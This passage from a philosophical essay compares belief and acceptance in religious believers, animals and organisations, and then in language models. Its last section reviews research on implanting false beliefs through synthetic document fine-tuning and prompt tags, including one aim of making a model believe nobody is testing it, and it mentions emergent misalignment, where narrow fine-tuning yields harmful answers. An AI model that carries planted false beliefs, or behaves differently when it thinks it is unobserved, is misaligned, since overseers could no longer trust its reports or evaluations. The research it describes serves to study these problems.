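The first answer makes part of the dispute a matter of definition. If an attitude must guide people in every relevant setting to count as a factual belief, no example could show that factual beliefs vary with the setting. The remaining question is how many ordinary opinions meet the definition and how many religious ones fail it. Van Leeuwen also makes an exception for lapses such as forgetting, so the man who drives to the closed tunnel can still factually believe that it is closed. A shopkeeper who does not think of God between calls to prayer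 might deserve the same exception.

The second answer is stronger, but Levy's account covers both ideas that are hard to understand and ideas that do not come to mind. It may also explain one of Van Leeuwen's examples better than he does. Barrett and Keil gave people stories in which God helps several people in need, without saying whether he helps them all at once or one at a time. People tended to remember him helping one and then another, although their religions taught that he could be everywhere. Van Leeuwen takes this to show that the doctrine does not guide their imagination as a factual belief would. But he agrees that some theological doctrines are hard to think with, and the doctrine that God can be everywhere at once may well be one of them.

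Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, likewise argues that religious and factual beliefs differ in content, not in attitude. The aspirin stories count against the simplest version of that view because their final sentences have the same content, but they are evidence only of how people describe each other.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

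The shopkeepers' behaviour fits religious credence, but it also fits fragmented belief, or a steady belief that they seldom think about. An experimenter could compare the call to prayer with a reminder of an ordinary fact. Suppose the shopkeepers know that a local business will double any large gift, and a loudspeaker in the market broadcasts a reminder a few times a day. If their generosity rises with each reminder and falls within 20 minutes, the effect of the call to prayer needs no special explanation. If the effect of the reminder lasts all afternoon, Van Leeuwen's view gains support.

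The Vezo answers fit acceptance, religious credence and fragmented belief. Some people may also have taken the questions about the ancestor and the corpse to be about different things. It would help to ask the same person both questions about the same dead man, and then show her the two answers together. If her beliefs are fragmented, she should see a mistake and want to correct one of the answers, but if she has a religious credence, she may see nothing to correct.

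Van Leeuwen cautions that such questions can bring the credence into play when they seem to test a person's faith, much as opening a refrigerator turns on the light. It would be safer to watch what people do when they don't think their faith is in question. For instance, an observer could note whether they lower their voices near the body before discussing the dead man's debts, and whether they still do so when they are only moving the coffin.

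Another of Van Leeuwen's examples is Marcus Ross, who earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago, while professing that the earth is less than 10,000 years old. Van Leeuwen concludes that Ross's religious credence did not govern his scientific hypotheses. But Ross may instead have believed in the young earth throughout and accepted the longer timescale, in Bratman's sense, in order to do geology. One could test this by checking which timescale he relied on outside both the laboratory and the church, for example when deciding whether to invest his savings in a mining company whose prospects depended on the age of the rock.

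For the cults, researchers could compare members who learned that their guru had lied with members who learned that he was cruel but had always told the truth. Only the lying undermines his testimony. If the members who learned of his cruelty left just as often, and gave up his doctrines as well, they were probably not treating his word simply as evidence.

Most of this research varies the setting or examines responses to evidence. Much less of it examines the effects of rewards or of how serious an error would be. Critics of Van Leeuwen argue that martyrs must believe what they die for. He replies, following Daniel Dennett, that nobody would die rather than deny that leaves grow on plants, so the martyr's attitude must differ from ordinary factual belief. But the martyr may care more about God than about leaves. Her refusal to deny her faith shows how much she values professing it, and she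 could value that as highly whether she believes the doctrine or only accepts it.

Nora's decision about her daughter's fever would show more about what she relies on. If she calls a doctor, she may still believe in the water but be unwilling to risk the child's health on it. If she gives the child only water, she is relying on the cure outside any ritual, even though the child could suffer badly if she is wrong. That is hard to reconcile with religious credence as Van Leeuwen describes it. The offer of 100 is less useful because, whatever her attitude to the cure, she might refuse it if she thinks it wrong to take money for honouring a saint.

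She may also differ from other pilgrims. Two pilgrims can drink from the same cup on the saint's day, and afterwards one will go back to her painkillers while the other throws his away. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, describes "true believers" who have a single picture of the world that includes God's creation, and who reject whatever conflicts with it. The review complains that Van Leeuwen presents no systematic evidence of how common such people are.

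## Animals and organisations

Nora can tell an observer in private what she expects the well water to do. A deer can't tell anyone what it expects, and a company speaks through people who may not share the view they announce. L. Jonathan Cohen thought that, of the two states, animals have only belief and organisations have only acceptance.

### What animals lack, according to Cohen and Frankish

Cohen's view follows from his definitions of belief as a disposition to feel that something is true and of acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. In a passage that Gilbert and Pilchman quote, he explains that organisations can put what they accept into words, as human adults can, but nothing chemical or physiological can stir feelings in them. They therefore accept and do not believe. The reverse is true of animals, which have bodies that produce feelings but no language in which to state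 a premise.

Language seems to matter because a policy covers cases that have not come up yet. A woman who decides to plan a party for sixty guests can remember the figure, notice when she has departed from it and tell the caterer. A dog that barks at the postman every morning may feel that he is dangerous, but it is hard to see what would make this a premise the dog had adopted and not just a fear.

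Keith Frankish, in *Mind and Supermind*, argues that people use the word "belief" for two kinds of state. Those in the "basic mind" are non-conscious, come in degrees, form passively and need no language. The "supermind" is conscious, often uses language and has all-or-nothing beliefs. It works through policies of using propositions as premises, an idea Frankish takes from Cohen. An outright belief is one kind of premising policy, and the lawyer's acceptance of her client's innocence is another. According to Toribio's review of the book, supermind beliefs are unique to humans.

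Cohen and Frankish agree that animals do not accept anything, but disagree about what animals have instead. Cohen can say that a dog believes its owner is at the door. On Frankish's theory, the dog has only some degree of confidence that she is, which is closer to a credence than to outright belief. Toribio questions whether all conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing and all non-conscious ones partial. If some non-conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing, a dog that runs to the door without hesitating may have one.

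Frankish, in *Evolving the Linguistic Mind*, also suggests that the upper level arose when early humans learned to talk to themselves and controlled this private speech with skills they had first developed for arguing in public. This hypothesis would explain why other species lack premising policies, but it is about the past and gives an observer no way to test a living animal.

*Animal Belief* (2000) argues that animals don't even have beliefs, because a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and both abilities require language. Suppose a dog watches its owner put a biscuit in the left-hand drawer, and she moves it to the right-hand one while the dog is outside. When the dog comes back, it finds nothing in the left drawer and tries the right. It may have no idea whether it was wrong about the drawer all along or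 somebody moved the biscuit.

The requirement seems too strong for belief, though it may be right for knowing that one has beliefs. The dog's expectation guided its search and ended when the drawer turned out to be empty, so the dog passes the test for evidence responsiveness. A small child who searched the same drawers would pass it in the same way.

### When prey run away

Some animal behaviour looks more like acceptance than belief. A deer may ignore a distant walker while it is eating fallen apples, but run from him at the same distance when there is only poor grass. It seems to treat him as harmless when it gains enough by staying, much as Bratman's builder uses one total for his plans and another for a bet.

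The biologists Ron Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill proposed in 1986 that prey do not simply run as soon as they notice a predator. Running interrupts a meal, while staying becomes more dangerous as the predator approaches, so prey should flee when staying begins to cost more than leaving. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that staying costs the deer 60/d when the walker is d metres away, and that leaving costs it F, the value of the food it gives up. It should run when

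60/d > F

or, put another way, when d is less than 60/F. On poor grass, where F is 5, it should run once the walker comes within 12 metres. Under the apple tree, where F is 12, it can wait until he is within 5 metres. If he stops 8 metres away, staying costs 7.5, so the deer should leave the grass but not the apples.

The deer has the same evidence about the walker in both places, and its behaviour changes with the stakes. But the rule doesn't require the deer to take for granted that he is harmless, because the figure of 7.5 already includes the chance that he will attack. The deer doesn't need to do the calculation either. Perhaps eating well dampens its alarm, and deer whose alarm faded by about the right amount left more young. Behaviour that varies with the stakes therefore doesn't prove that an animal accepts anything.

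A rigid response would not prove that an animal accepts something. A pigeon that flies up at every sudden shadow behaves like a shooting instructor who treats every gun as loaded, but the instructor expects the gun in her hand to be empty and can explain why she keeps to her rule. A researcher could look for a similar gap between expectation and behaviour in the pigeon by measuring its heart rate as it flees a cardboard hawk it has seen a hundred times. If its heart rate hardly rose, the pigeon might not expect an attack, but it could still be fleeing out of habit.

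Better evidence would come from a decision the pigeon had not faced before. Suppose it stayed calm near the cardboard hawk but built its first nest well out of the hawk's sight, and then fed beside the hawk when food was scarce. The researcher would have to explain why it took the danger into account in one decision and ignored it in another. But a faint fear that affects nesting more than feeding might explain this behaviour, and the researcher could not ask the pigeon which explanation was right.

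Self-control is not enough to show acceptance. A dog can learn to leave a biscuit on its paw until its owner gives a command, but it still watches the biscuit and drools. A juror who sets aside a confession has to keep it out of her reasoning as well as her actions.

### Views that no member holds

Organisations have language, and their members often write down what they are taking for granted. Cohen describes organisations as "typically engaged in accepting premises or pursuing goals". When people say that a nation believes something, he thinks they are normally speaking figuratively and mean that most of its members or official representatives believe it.

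Margaret Gilbert has shown that counting members' beliefs gives the wrong results about what a group believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, by Deborah Tollefsen, describes a company with two committees that have the same members. One is drawing up a dress code and the other is assessing the telephone system. Every member thinks that spandex trousers are unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so too. The dress code committee may well hold that view, but it would be odd to say that the telephone committee does.

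A group can also adopt a view that none of its members holds. In another of Tollefsen's examples, politicians vote to ban a kind of abortion because their constituents want the ban, although none of the politicians personally thinks there should be one. Voting procedures can produce the same result without such pressure, as in the work by Philip Pettit that Gilbert and Pilchman mention. Suppose three people must decide whether a job candidate is a good teacher, a good researcher and a good colleague, and they settle each point by a separate majority vote.

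| | Good teacher | Good researcher | Good colleague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes |

The committee reports that the candidate meets all three criteria. Every member thinks that she fails one of them.

K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers conclude from cases where a group's view differs from its members' views that groups accept propositions but never believe them. Wray draws the distinction much as Cohen does, and stresses that people often accept something to pursue a goal. The politicians chose their view to pursue a goal, without believing it, so it fits his description of acceptance. He adds that if groups' views were beliefs, groups would often look irrational, because they would keep changing their beliefs for irrelevant reasons.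 For example, if the politicians drop the ban after their constituents lose interest, they may have lost their reason for accepting the view, even though they have learned nothing new about abortion.

Two people can also jointly accept a description that one of them disbelieves. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (Saget and Guyomard, 2008) describes a telephone call in which Laura, who has returned to Berlin after two years, suggests lunch at "Chez Dominique". Tom knows that the restaurant has changed its name, but he says "Ok" because they both know which place she means. The old name is good enough for arranging lunch. If he were posting her a letter, a wrong address would not work, even if they both knew which house they meant.

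The appointments committee is a harder case for Wray. Each member votes on the evidence, and nobody chooses the final result because it would be useful. Wray could answer that the members chose the voting procedure to help them fill the post, and that they could set the result aside with another vote. The second answer is better, because Anna could not, just by voting, stop believing that the candidate teaches badly.

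### Can a group decide to believe?

Gilbert calls those who reject group belief "rejectionists". On her account, the members of a group collectively believe something when they are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Roughly, this means that they have openly shown they are ready to act together as a single believer would, and none of them can withdraw alone. If Anna tells a newspaper that the new lecturer can't teach, her colleagues are entitled to rebuke her unless she makes clear that she is speaking for herself.

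Gilbert argues that a group's collective belief need not be acceptance, because the group may never have willed it. If one of six strangers in a railway carriage says that it is far too stuffy and the others murmur their agreement, then on her account they become a group with a collective belief. The group did not exist a moment earlier, so it could not have decided to form the belief.

The argument assumes that a person must first choose to accept a proposition. Cohen's definition doesn't require this, because a person can accept something either by having a policy or by adopting one. A woman may drift over the years into a policy of never lending books, and the passengers could similarly come to share a premise for deciding whether to open a window.

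Raul Hakli's discussion of the distinction focuses on whether a group can form a view at will. In Gilbert's example, Fran and Trudy agree that they need to believe their future is bright. Gilbert says this does not yet give them the belief, because they still have to make a second commitment, perhaps when Trudy cheerfully announces that their future is bright and Fran agrees. Hakli replies that this second step requires nothing special. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that somebody might interrupt the couple before they take it, or they might lose interest.

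Hakli's argument is the stronger one. Raising an arm is voluntary, even though someone can also interrupt a man who is about to do it. If a stranger offered Fran and Trudy money to adopt the view, they could adopt it within a minute, but neither could come to expect a bright future that quickly. The view they share therefore passes the reward test for acceptance, while their private expectations do not.

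Tollefsen suggests that people's inability to believe at will comes from human limits that a group might not share. But Bernard Williams's argument was about what belief is, and it seems to apply to groups as well. If a committee knows that it adopted a statement whether or not it was true, its members can hardly treat the statement as their best account of the facts.

Tollefsen also takes talk of organisations' attitudes literally because courts hold companies responsible for what they do. She mentions lawsuits against tobacco firms, and argues that a company cannot be responsible for an act it did not intend. That may support attributing intentions to companies, but it does not clearly support attributing beliefs to them. If a firm's directors set its prices on the premise that smokers could not easily stop, a court could hold that against the firm without asking whether it also believed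 the premise.

Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that the whole dispute may be misguided. Philosophers developed the concepts of "belief" and "acceptance" by thinking about individuals, so perhaps neither fits groups exactly. Gilbert and Pilchman recommend studying groups in their own right, then asking what belief has in common in people, groups and perhaps animals. Their warning about the words is sensible, but the tests are still useful, because an investor needs to know whether a company would change its forecast for a bribe, whatever philosophers call the forecast.

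Jennifer Lackey agrees with Gilbert that groups have beliefs but ties them more closely to what the members believe. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets out her two conditions for group belief. A significant percentage of the group's operative members must believe the proposition, and combining the bases of their beliefs must not produce a substantively incoherent set. Operative members are those with the authority to settle the group's view, such as a company's directors. By this standard, the appointments committee does not believe its own report, because none of its members believes it.

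Lackey also requires an account of group belief to allow for group lies. Suppose the directors of a tobacco firm all think that its cigarettes cause cancer, but agree that the firm's position will be that the cigarettes do not. If that agreement were enough for belief, the firm would sincerely believe what it told its customers. On Lackey's account it would be lying, which seems right. However, her account has trouble with the telephone committee. All its operative members believe that spandex is unsuitable, presumably for compatible reasons, so she would need a further condition to avoid attributing that belief to the committee.

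Bratman explains how people act together without treating the group as a separate believer or agent. On his account, two people share an intention to wash the dishes if each intends that they wash them together, because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and if all this is common knowledge between them. They need not use the same methods, but one cannot insist on a brand of soap that the other refuses to use. Shared premises could work the same way. The sisters planning their parents' party each accept the agreed number of guests, and the pair need not be a separate agent that accepts it too.

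Bratman extended his planning theory to institutions in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). Institutions have an obvious use for acceptance in a planning theory, since their members need common premises. It is less obvious that an institution also needs beliefs, because its members already have their own.

### One company and three sales figures

Consider a company that makes electric heaters. Its analyst expects it to sell between 7,000 and 13,000 this winter and thinks every number in that range is equally likely, so her best estimate is 10,000. The production department plans for sales of 12,000. The finance department assumes sales of 8,000 in the accounts it prepares for the bank.

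Both departments have the analyst's report. If the company runs out of heaters, it loses a profit of 50 on each one it could have sold, while each unsold heater costs 10 to store. The 12,000th heater has a one in six chance of finding a buyer, so the expected gain from making it just equals the expected cost:

1/6 × 50 = 5/6 × 10 ≈ 8.3

Production should therefore stop there. The finance department is more worried about promising the bank too much, so it uses a figure that sales have a five in six chance of reaching.

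The planner who worked this out did not have to take anything for granted. But the transport manager, who never saw the calculation, books lorries as if customers will buy all 12,000 heaters. He may have read the report and expect sales of about 10,000, in which case he accepts the higher figure without believing it.

The departments' figures could also differ because the finance department had an old report and nobody had noticed. The company would then have something like fragmented belief. An auditor could check by showing both department heads the two figures together. If they explain what each figure is for and leave both unchanged, the figures are acceptances. If one of them sees a mistake and corrects it, the company probably just failed to pass on some information.

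The auditor can then change the stakes. If storing an unsold heater cost 50 instead of 10, production should plan for 10,000, because the last heater would need an even chance of selling to be worth making. The analyst's estimate would stay the same. But news of a mild winter might lower her whole range by 1,000, and then both departments should lower their figures too. If the bank said it no longer minded a shortfall, finance could switch to 10,000 even though nobody had learned anything about the demand for heaters.

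The figures of 12,000 and 8,000 have the features expected of acceptances. The estimate of 10,000 is more like a belief, since it is the same in both departments and changes with the evidence but not with the consequences of error. Lackey would call it the company's belief if enough of the directors shared it on compatible grounds. Cohen would not, because he defines belief in terms of feelings and a company has none, but someone who rejects his definition has less reason to agree.

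But the estimate follows the evidence only because the directors let it. They could vote to raise it to 14,000 to impress investors, but the analyst would still expect sales of 10,000, because she could not change her own expectation by voting. If production went on planning for 12,000 and finance for 8,000 after the vote, the auditor would have good reason to think the company was still relying on the analyst's old estimate and had lied to its investors.

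## Artificial agents and language models

The auditor could tell the heater company's plans from its estimate because employees had written both down and could explain them. Engineers can stop an artificial agent's program at any point and read every number it is using, but they often do not know what the numbers stand for.

### Acting as though certain

Researchers who study deception by AI systems need a definition of belief that fits machines, because deceiving someone usually means getting them to believe something the deceiver does not believe. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate definitions from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Ward and colleagues. Under these definitions, an agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it were certain that the proposition is true. It believes the proposition if it accepts it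 and would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false.

The second condition excludes agents whose behaviour has nothing to do with the proposition. A timer that switches on the heating at six every morning behaves just as it would if it were certain that Paris is in France. But it does not believe this, because no observation of Paris would change its behaviour.

But the condition does not exclude the lawyer. She plans her defence as though she were certain her client is innocent, and she would plan it differently if she watched a recording of him taking the money. On these definitions she believes he is innocent, although her credence may be only 0.1.

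An artificial agent could pass as a believer in the same way. Suppose a program plans routes for a delivery van and assigns a probability of 0.1 to a bridge being closed. A detour costs 4, and reaching a closed bridge costs 60. The expected cost of trying the bridge is 0.1 × 60 = 6, so the program chooses the detour, as it would if it were certain that the bridge was closed. If a camera showed traffic crossing, the program would send the van over the bridge. It therefore meets both conditions for believing that the bridge is closed, even though it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bridge being open.

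In Bratman's sense, the program does not accept that the bridge is closed either, because it never uses that claim as a premise. A second decision would show this. For a cyclist who can easily turn round, a closed bridge might mean a loss of only 2, so the expected loss from trying it is 0.2 and the program would recommend the bridge. Ward's definitions would work better if they required an agent to act as though certain in several decisions with different stakes. They could not require this in every decision, though, because they would then imply that Bratman did not believe his ladder was sound.

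An engineer can settle the matter for the route planner by finding the 0.1 in its memory, but a language model has no entry labelled "probability that the bridge is closed".

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

A language model takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts a large body of text well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on selected material or on people's ratings of its answers.

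Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of measuring a person's credences, such as offering bets, do not work on language models. A model cannot collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter its activations and start every conversation from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a pattern that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine its output.

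A truth probe is a small, separate program that receives a language model's activations but not the sentence that produced them. Researchers train it on activations from sentences they know to be true or false, then use it to classify new ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief, and a pattern in the activations can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

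The first is accuracy. The pattern should mostly mark truths as true on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because other properties can coincide with truth in a set of sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that worked well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

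Coherence requires that the markings fit together. If the pattern marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the denials of both as false. A researcher can check this without knowing where the cup is. But a pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe could be almost as coherent as one that tracks what is true, so coherence is not enough either.

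Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that models do not meet this requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the representation could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

The last standard is use. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher alters its activations to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that marking. This standard does not separate belief from acceptance, because people also use the premises they accept.

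Uniformity concerns how a model marks truth across different propositions, while context invariance concerns its attitude to one proposition across practical contexts. A model could mark truths about cities and numbers in the same way, yet mark "the client is innocent" as true when drafting his defence and as false when advising him on a plea. Another model could mark truths about cities and numbers differently, yet keep the same attitude to each claim in every context.

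A researcher who uses a probe to test for context invariance still needs uniformity, in the sense that the model must mark truth the same way in each context. If the probe classifies a sentence as true in one context and false in another, the model's attitude to the sentence may have changed, or the second context may have changed how the model marks truth. To find out which, the researcher can check whether the probe still classifies other sentences correctly in the second context.

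### The dispute over whether models believe anything

Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because fundamentally all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and in the process they came to track the truth about many things. A model might similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

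Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise a different doubt. They grant for the sake of argument that models represent the world, but point out that not every representation is a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. Pre-training shapes a model's states only to help predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, it would serve that purpose despite being false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only ordinary pre-training has no beliefs.

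Hofweber and colleagues think a language model's states can acquire truth as a standard through fine-tuning, if people reward the model for truthful answers. Connecting the model to a camera or pre-training it on text selected for its truth might do the same. One difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that human raters can reward only what they think is true.

If they are right about pre-training, what it produces resembles acceptance in one respect, because a falsehood can be perfectly good if it is useful. But pre-training has the same purpose throughout, whereas the lawyer's purposes at her desk differ from those at brunch. Researchers can find out whether a model treats one claim more like a belief than another without settling this dispute.

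### Facts from training and facts from a prompt

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of getting a language model to treat false claims as true. The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

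The simplest method was to state the claim in a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's questions. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false claim as true, and researchers train the target model on them. For each claim, they used 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. After training, the prompt does not have to mention the claim, because the model's parameters have changed.

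The prompted and fine-tuned models both tended to work from the false claim even in tasks that did not mention it, though less reliably when it was blatantly false. These tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models' claims. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The fine-tuned models kept most of their claims, except some of the most implausible, while the prompted models often gave theirs up.

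A prompted model therefore behaves somewhat like the lawyer, who assumes her client's innocence at work but drops the assumption when a friend asks what she really thinks. But the user's challenge was also a new instruction. A model that only follows the latest instruction would use the false claim when the prompt supports it and abandon it when the user objects, even if it had no separate belief about the claim.

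The truth probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim had been prompted or fine-tuned. So the prompted claims, which the models gave up readily, looked much like the fine-tuned ones inside the model. The probes may detect what the model is treating as true in the present text, whether or not it would still do so when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and left 20 other topics unaltered. They then trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, but after synthetic document fine-tuning they missed every false claim about events later than the model's original training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

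The probe might be able to tell the implanted claims apart even if the model believes them. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference.

The model did not always rely even on claims it had been fine-tuned on. After training on a false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when the researchers had it criticise a text stating the law. This looks more like fragmentation than acceptance, because nobody had given the model a reason to rely on the law for one purpose and reject it for the other.

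### Playing Aristotle

A model that plays Aristotle will say that the sun goes round the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for signs that such role-play changes more than the model's words. They used ten historical figures and five general characters from particular periods. For each one, they collected false claims the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false claims the character would have rejected on the same topics.

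The researchers created the characters in several ways, including system prompts. In persona fine-tuning, they trained a model on 300 questions with answers in character. A deeper method, which they call Open Character Training, starts from a short description of a character's voice and outlook. They trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, then trained it on descriptions of itself in character.

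Models with emergent misalignment served as a comparison. In these models, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. To test how firmly a model would stand by a claim, they inserted the claim into the conversation as its own earlier answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

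| Training | Shift on truth probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable, because the probe figure is for claims about historical atrocities and the people behind them, while the other two figures cover a wider range of subjects.

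After persona fine-tuning, the models gave the character's identity 98.4 per cent of the time when asked who they were. But the probe's reading barely changed, and the models usually backed down when the user objected, which fits pretence better than belief.

After deeper character training, the model defended its claims more than four times as often, but the probe moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that such training is beginning to change the model's representation of truth. However, better acting could explain part of the result, because the prompt describing the character was still in place during the challenge, and anyone playing Aristotle well should defend his astronomy. A stronger test would remove that prompt and have the model help a client plan a satellite's orbit.

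The probe readings also need careful interpretation because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how coherent it is. The claims that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. Perhaps they already looked partly true because many old books assert them.

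The pattern was similar on Qwen3-8B. Persona fine-tuning moved the probe's output by 0.04, and deeper character training moved it by 0.089. After the deeper training, the model defended 41.6 per cent of its claims.

### A model that acts on whatever its prompt states

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires new training for each false claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any claim in a special "facts" tag at the start of its prompt. They hoped this would make it easier to study how models behave when they believe something false about their situation, for example that nobody is testing them.

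Sutradhar and Roger worked mainly with Qwen3-8B. Other models generated roughly 10,000 false claims on 31 subjects, along with documents that assumed each claim was true. Each training example had a claim in the tag, followed by a document about it. They also included some true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, and trained the model to answer these as it had before.

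They then tested the model on claims that were not used in training. An answer counted as belief only if it followed the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The model wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" in its reasoning and calculated an age of 28, assuming the year was 2023.

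Some of the questions are weak tests of belief. One required calculating the number of years between Facebook's founding and Python's invention "based on this account". Someone who merely supposed the account was true could answer it correctly.

Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning its source. To test whether the model would keep the claim under push-back, they had the user object twice. It did so in 47 per cent of conversations before the reinforcement learning and 55 per cent after it, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Fine-tuning separately on each claim produced greater resistance.

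They also examined the model's activations with a "Jacobian lens", which shows which words the activations at a given layer point towards. At the end of the tag, they counted how many of the top ten words were similar to "false" and "wrong". The average count for the original model was 0.534 after a false claim and 0.007 after a true one, compared with 0.013 and 0.010 for the model trained on the documents. By this measure, the trained model's activations were almost the same after false claims in the tag as after true ones.

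Sutradhar and Roger caution that behaviour cannot show whether a model believes a claim or has only learned to follow it. The extra stage makes the two even harder to tell apart, because it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes.

### Is the prompt a context or a piece of evidence?

The trained model's attitude combines features that do not usually occur together. It depends on the prompt, much as acceptance depends on the practical context. But the model's activations resemble those for a true claim, and the model presents the claim as something it remembers, whereas the lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent does not seem to remember it as a fact.

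Sutradhar and Roger deliberately made the attitude depend on whether the prompt contained the tag. They tried three learning rates, which set how much each training example changes the model. All three worked equally well when the tag was present, but at the two higher rates the model also asserted false claims when the tag was missing, so they chose the lowest rate. Because they selected for this dependence on the tag, it is poor evidence about whether the resulting state is belief or acceptance.

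A prompt can also be a kind of testimony. Suppose a man forgets everything overnight and each morning reads a note in his pocket saying that his sister lives in Leeds. While he has the note, he may really believe that she does. If someone takes the note away, he stops believing it because he has lost his only evidence. A model that keeps no memory between conversations is in a similar position. Removing the tag also removes any evidence it provided, so comparing the model with and without the tag is not a clean test of context invariance.

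A better test would keep the tag and change the purpose of the request. With the false claim about Apple in the tag, one user could ask for a quiz question, another for the founding date to put in a legal document, and a third for the model to look for mistakes in its own prompt. A model that believed the claim should rely on it for all three requests, while one that had accepted it only to help with quizzes should use it only for the first. Different answers might still come from fragmentation, as with the false law of gravity, so the researcher should also check whether the model corrects itself when shown both answers.

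Testimony from a better source normally carries more weight. The researcher could label the same claim as an extract from the company's registration papers or as an entry in a list of popular mistakes. If the model relied on the claim equally in both cases, it would seem to be following the tag rather than believing the claim, since a believer should care about the source.

In training, though, the document after the tag nearly always agreed with it. The tag was therefore excellent evidence about what the text would say next, but not about the world. Someone who reads on the back of a novel that Napoleon won at Waterloo can use the claim to predict the story without believing that he won. The model may have learned only that text after this tag treats the claim as true, which is the doubt Hofweber and colleagues raise about pre-training.

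The lens does not rule this out, because its reading of activations is based on their likely effect on the model's words. Training made the model less likely to dispute claims in the tag, so words like "wrong" might disappear from the reading for that reason alone. Training also reduced the average count of such words from 1.74 to about 0.3 for false statements in the system prompt without the tag.

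Before reinforcement learning, the lens reading for a claim did not predict whether the model would keep the claim when the user objected (correlation 0.03). Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, so the model was less likely to keep claims for which the lens showed more signs of falsity. The lens seems to detect something relevant to how firmly the model holds a claim after this training, though that may not be belief.

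Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge, so they counted any mention of the tag or the rest of the prompt as a failure. This rule is also a problem because a speaker can name the source of a claim and still believe it, as a driver can when saying "the radio says the tunnel is closed." The model was especially likely to name its source for events later than its training data, as a person might when passing on news she has just read.

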